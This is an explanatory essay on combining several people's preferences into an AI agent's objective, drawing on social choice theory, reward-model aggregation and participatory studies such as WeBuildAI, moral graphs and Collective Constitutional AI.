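Some agents have several users, such as one that serves a household through a shared television. Others affect people who never use them, such as a seller with whom an assistant haggles. A popular agent can also harm the public even if it does exactly what each user wants. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example of political campaigns. A model may faithfully help its user win votes, but competition between campaigns could make such models so persuasive that they damage public debate.

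Feeds can have the same problem. Suppose 10,000 people can each choose to see angrier political posts. Doing so gives a person 0.5 points of enjoyment but makes public debate slightly worse, which takes 0.0001 points from everyone. Each person gains by choosing the angrier posts, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses them, each person gains 0.5 points and loses 1. All 10,000 could endorse their own settings and still wish that everyone had chosen differently, so they need a rule that covers all of them.

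### Where a user's own authority ends

Users could decide whatever affects only themselves and leave the rest to a shared procedure, but the boundary is hard to draw because almost everything a user does affects somebody else. A late night, for example, affects the user's colleagues the next day.

Noise through a bedroom wall is clearly the partner's business. If the user wears headphones and the partner only disapproves of true crime, most people would say it is not the partner's business. The case of a partner who misses the user's company every evening is less clear. People with different ideas about marriage will disagree on whether that is a harm, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

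Even a boundary that everyone accepts can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always both give people the final say over private matters and respect preferences that everyone shares. Suppose a prudish flatmate would most like nobody to watch a violent film, but would rather watch it than let the other flatmate, a fan, enjoy it. The fan would most like the prude to have to watch it, but would rather watch it themselves than have nobody watch it. If each decides only about their own viewing, the fan watches the film and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. This drawback seems acceptable, because their shared preference is mostly a wish to interfere with each other.

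### Three flatmates and two evenings

When a decision affects several people, somebody has to combine their objectives. Suppose three flatmates share the evening agent. Option A is a loud thriller in the living room until midnight. Two flatmates rate it 9, but the third, who sleeps next door and starts work at five in the morning, rates it 1. Option B is a quieter film that ends at ten, and all three rate it 6.

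| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 6.33 | 6 | A |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Protect the worst off (highest minimum) | 1 | 6 | B |
| Bargaining, if failure leaves everyone with 3 | Third flatmate refuses | Everyone gains 3 | B |
| Fixed right to quiet after 23:00 | Violates it | Respects it | B |

The case for averaging is that Option A creates more enjoyment overall, since two people gain 3 points each and the third loses 5. This assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which is doubtful if one flatmate gives high scores more readily than the others. Averaging also lets many small gains outweigh a serious loss to one person.

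Protecting the worst off prevents this but can leave everyone else much worse off. If a third option scored 9, 9 and 5, the rule would still choose B, so two people would each give up 3 points for the other person to gain 1.

A compromise is to multiply the scores, which gives a measure called Nash welfare. Option A gets 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 and Option B gets 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this measure favours options with broad approval over those that benefit one group at another's expense.

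The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the flatmates don't agree. If the agent plays the thriller by default, the two fans have no reason to accept anything else. An operator that sets the default therefore influences the result.

A fixed right is easy to understand and doesn't depend on anyone's rating. It can be too rigid, for instance when the third flatmate is away, so its holder should be able to waive it. Rights only rule options out, so the household still needs a way to choose among the rest. For the evening agent, it seems reasonable to protect sleep with a right and then average the flatmates' ratings of the remaining options.

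The choice of rule also affects how engineers build the agent. A weighted average of several reward functions is itself a reward function, so the agent can learn from it in the usual way. Protecting the worst-off person is harder. Suppose two flatmates take turns choosing a film, and each film scores 9 for the person who chose it and 1 for the other. If the agent's reward each night is the lower of the two scores, taking turns gives a reward of 1, and a dull film that both rate 4 looks better. But over two nights, taking turns gives each person 10 points, while dull films give them 8. The agent therefore has to keep track of each person's total.

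*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a system that learns a separate reward function for each stakeholder, applies a range of rules called "compromise functions", and selects the one that does best on a chosen set of measures. In two case studies, it did better on several measures than systems that relied only on predictions. Somebody still has to choose the measures, and that choice can determine which rule the system selects.

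### Exaggerated ratings

Vineis and colleagues assume that people report their preferences honestly, but the third flatmate can gain by exaggerating. If they rate Option A 0 and Option B 10, the averages become 6 and 7.33, and B wins. The other two can respond by rating A 10 and B 0, which puts A ahead by 6.67 to 3.33. Once everyone exaggerates like this, averaging gives the same result as a majority vote, and the ratings no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

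*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the median as one remedy for dishonest ratings. Suppose three people would honestly rate an AI's response 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to their true rating, but the median stays at 6. Someone who only wants to bring the median closer to their true rating can never gain by lying.

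But the median can't protect the third flatmate. Option A's median score is 9 and Option B's is 6, and neither would change however much the third flatmate hated the thriller. A rule that ignores exaggerated reports of suffering also ignores accurate ones, which is another reason to protect the most serious interests with rights.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rankings of three or more options. Arrow asked for a rule with these properties:

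- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship has all of them. One person's strict preferences would always become the group's, whatever anyone else wanted.

Voting rules used in practice usually lack the last property, and different rules can then produce different winners. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

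| Rule | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count: 2 points for first place, 1 for second | C gets 25, B 24, A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff: remove the option with the fewest first places, then count again | C goes out, and A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs: drop the narrowest majority if majorities form a cycle | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so A's 12–11 win over B goes | B |

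If three such rules agree, the operator can be fairly confident that the group has a favourite. If they disagree, the operator shouldn't describe any winner as simply "what users want".

Group decisions can be fair despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the flatmates' choice, because they have only two options and majority voting works consistently for two. It also concerns rankings, so it doesn't rule out averaging ratings if they are comparable between people. Majority voting can also work with more than two options. If each flatmate has an ideal time for switching off and prefers times closer to it, the middle person's ideal beats every other time in a majority vote.

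Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should openly choose a rule for combining people's preferences instead of leaving it implicit in the training process. For example, a jury could rank several responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule could combine the rankings before they are used to train the reward model. They also suggest that groups who disagree deeply might sometimes be better off with separate AI systems. Separate systems would let people watch different things in private, but wouldn't settle a dispute about noise in a shared flat.

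### The voting rule inside a reward model

Standard training already applies a voting rule implicitly. Developers often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function with the Bradley-Terry model. If the three flatmates compare the two evenings, two choose A and one chooses B, so the best-fitting reward for A is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than for B. This difference would be the same if the third flatmate had only slightly preferred the quieter film.

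Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, this method ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. It therefore tends to favour a response that most people find acceptable over one that some love and others hate. This tendency may suit a general assistant, but it can also make the assistant bland.

Adding near-copies of an option can change the result of a vote. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant gets the most first choices. The Borda count is also vulnerable to near-copies. This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer, and an operator could change the result just by generating more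 of them.

A more surprising failure can occur when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Even if everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted reward can rank the other higher, because the same weights also have to explain many other comparisons. Halpern and colleagues don't expect unanimity to be common, but ordinary voting rules would rank the unanimously preferred response higher.

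If a developer asks each person for only one comparison, a population that hardly cares can look the same as one evenly split between people with strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, the developer can tell them apart by asking each person for a second comparison, and could then aim for something other than the average.

### WeBuildAI and the food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with people who were all affected by a shared objective. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organizations such as food pantries. Volunteers deliver the food. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could make the system fairer but require longer drives.

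The 23 participants came from four groups: staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Each built a model of how they would allocate donations:

1. The researchers chose factors that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews, including travel time, poverty rate, the number of people an organization serves, and the time since its last donation.
2. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. Software used their answers to learn a weight for each factor.
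3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their learned models.
4. Those 15 saw both models as graphs, along with the cases on which the models disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better.

Ten participants chose the learned model and five chose the rules they had written themselves. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched participants' answers about 83% of the time on average, and the written rules about 78%. One participant thought policy should come from principles rather than individual cases, and so chose the written rules even though they were less accurate (76% compared with 90%).

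The method used to elicit preferences also affected what people asked for. One staff member emphasised travel time when making comparisons, because the questions reminded them of daily operations, but prioritised poverty and income when writing rules. They finally chose the practical version, but an operator that had used only written rules would have recorded a more idealistic objective.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. With m recipients, a model gives m − k points to the one it ranks in position k, and the system adds up the points. A staff member then chooses from the top twelve.

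The groups had unequal shares of the vote. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave staff 46%, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff took part, compared with six donors, so each staff member's ranking counted more than eight times as much as each donor's. Participants, including the donors, thought donors should have little influence because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

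### What the votes changed

In *WeBuildAI*, the researchers tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| | Staff's actual choices | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
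| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poorer areas, without making drives longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

This was a simulation on past data, so volunteers might have refused some of the deliveries. The study also did not compare the collectively built algorithm with one written by staff alone. Busy staff tended to pick organizations they remembered, and any software that considered every organization might have corrected much of that. The results show that a collectively built objective can work well, but they do not show that voting caused the improvement.

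In interviews, all the participants said the open process made the algorithm and the organization seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more positive towards the organization or more sympathetic to its difficulties. But the participants had volunteered and spent hours with the researchers, and one said they trusted the algorithm partly because they had come to know the people building it. People who only read about the process might not feel the same.

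The clients who ate the food had no vote, and staff at recipient organizations spoke for them. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for these clients, and the researchers reasoned that they knew little about the delivery process. A pantry manager knows when fresh food runs out, but may also prefer deliveries that are easy to store. The researchers planned to include clients in later work.

The researchers thought strategic answers were unlikely to benefit the people giving them, because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions. That is plausible when there are hundreds of possible recipients, but the argument is weaker for three flatmates who make a similar choice every night and can see exactly how their ratings affect it.

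The later paper *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests extending the method to models contributed by different people, which could vote in the same way. The researchers assembled and ran their own system centrally, and the paper calls collective governance a possible next step.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and voting as ways to combine values. They argue that people often disagree because they have different situations in mind, and that an average loses this information. People also learn, so the most popular value may not be the wisest. Bargaining avoids averaging but is hard to organise among very large numbers of people.

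Their alternative is a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in particular contexts. OpenAI funded the first trial, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier write-up of the project. It involved 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

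GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider when replying. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card". The card makes a vague word such as "honesty" more specific, since one person might mean admitting the limits of the evidence and another might mean choosing words that won't mislead. About 97% of participants got a card.

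Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints.

The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values in each context. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so if people think A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, some of B's support reaches D through A. In the abortion case, a value from someone with relevant experience rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one example, but it shows how researchers could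 use the method to find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. However, GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been judging how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. Researchers could test for this by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If they also call that person wiser, an arrow in the graph is weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

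The trial also ended before any model was trained. The flatmates could use the same method to agree that noticing who is asleep is wiser than making the most of every evening, but they would still have to decide what time to turn the sound down.

### A constitution from public votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on public input using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares responses against written principles to supply the training reward. Anthropic normally wrote these principles itself. Here, 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

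The researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus to avoid simply following the majority. Software sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares. The software found two groups. If the larger group contained two-thirds of participants and 95% of them supported a statement, but only half of the smaller group did, overall support would be 80%. The score would be 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

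The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

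*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose apply to everyone. Group-aware consensus answers the objection only for minorities that the software identifies as a group. If there are two groups, and 4% of each strongly oppose a statement while everyone else supports it, the score is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, and the statement passes easily.

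The constitution mostly leaves out statements on which the groups disagree, so it gives the least guidance on the most disputed questions. The selected principles can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the trade-offs to the model. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize some of the principles as too vague to guide the model, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle. Participants could therefore endorse the text without knowing how much it affected the model's behaviour.

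### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

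Average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec occasionally, or that four-fifths of people always agree with it and the rest never do. These cases call for very different responses, so an operator should also publish how agreement varies between people. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements within the crowd matter and that no single default will satisfy everyone.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not take the final proposals back to participants, so it can't be sure that it interpreted them correctly. Participants also judged each response in isolation, so OpenAI learned what they preferred in particular cases but not what they would endorse after weighing the consequences. For example, they could favour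 allowing erotica without having to consider the safety of children.

### Outvoted people and rejected results

Even when a vote is fair, the same people can lose every time. One remedy is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for citizens to divide a public budget, using a rule that gives every voter an equal virtual share of the money. A project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it from their shares, so a third of the voters control roughly a third of the budget. Afterwards, each participant receives a "voting receipt" showing how the procedure spent their share.

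The flatmates could divide their evenings in the same way, with each choosing ten a month. This would work well for disagreements about taste, but it would be a poor way to protect the third flatmate's sleep, since ten quiet nights don't make up for twenty bad ones.

A monthly receipt would also help the household notice when the procedure is failing. If one person's ratings average 3 while the others' average 8, or if one person has lost nearly every close decision, the flatmates should reconsider the rule. The operator could rerun the month's decisions under a different rule. If most of the outcomes change, they depend more on the rule than on anything the flatmates agree about.

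People may accept a procedure and still reject its result. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but trusted the organization less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty. Someone who considers the moral graph fair might be appalled by the advice it produces about abortion. Their acceptance of the procedure gives the operator a reason to go ahead when people must share one objective. But it doesn't align the agent with their values, and the operator shouldn't count them among those who endorse the objective.
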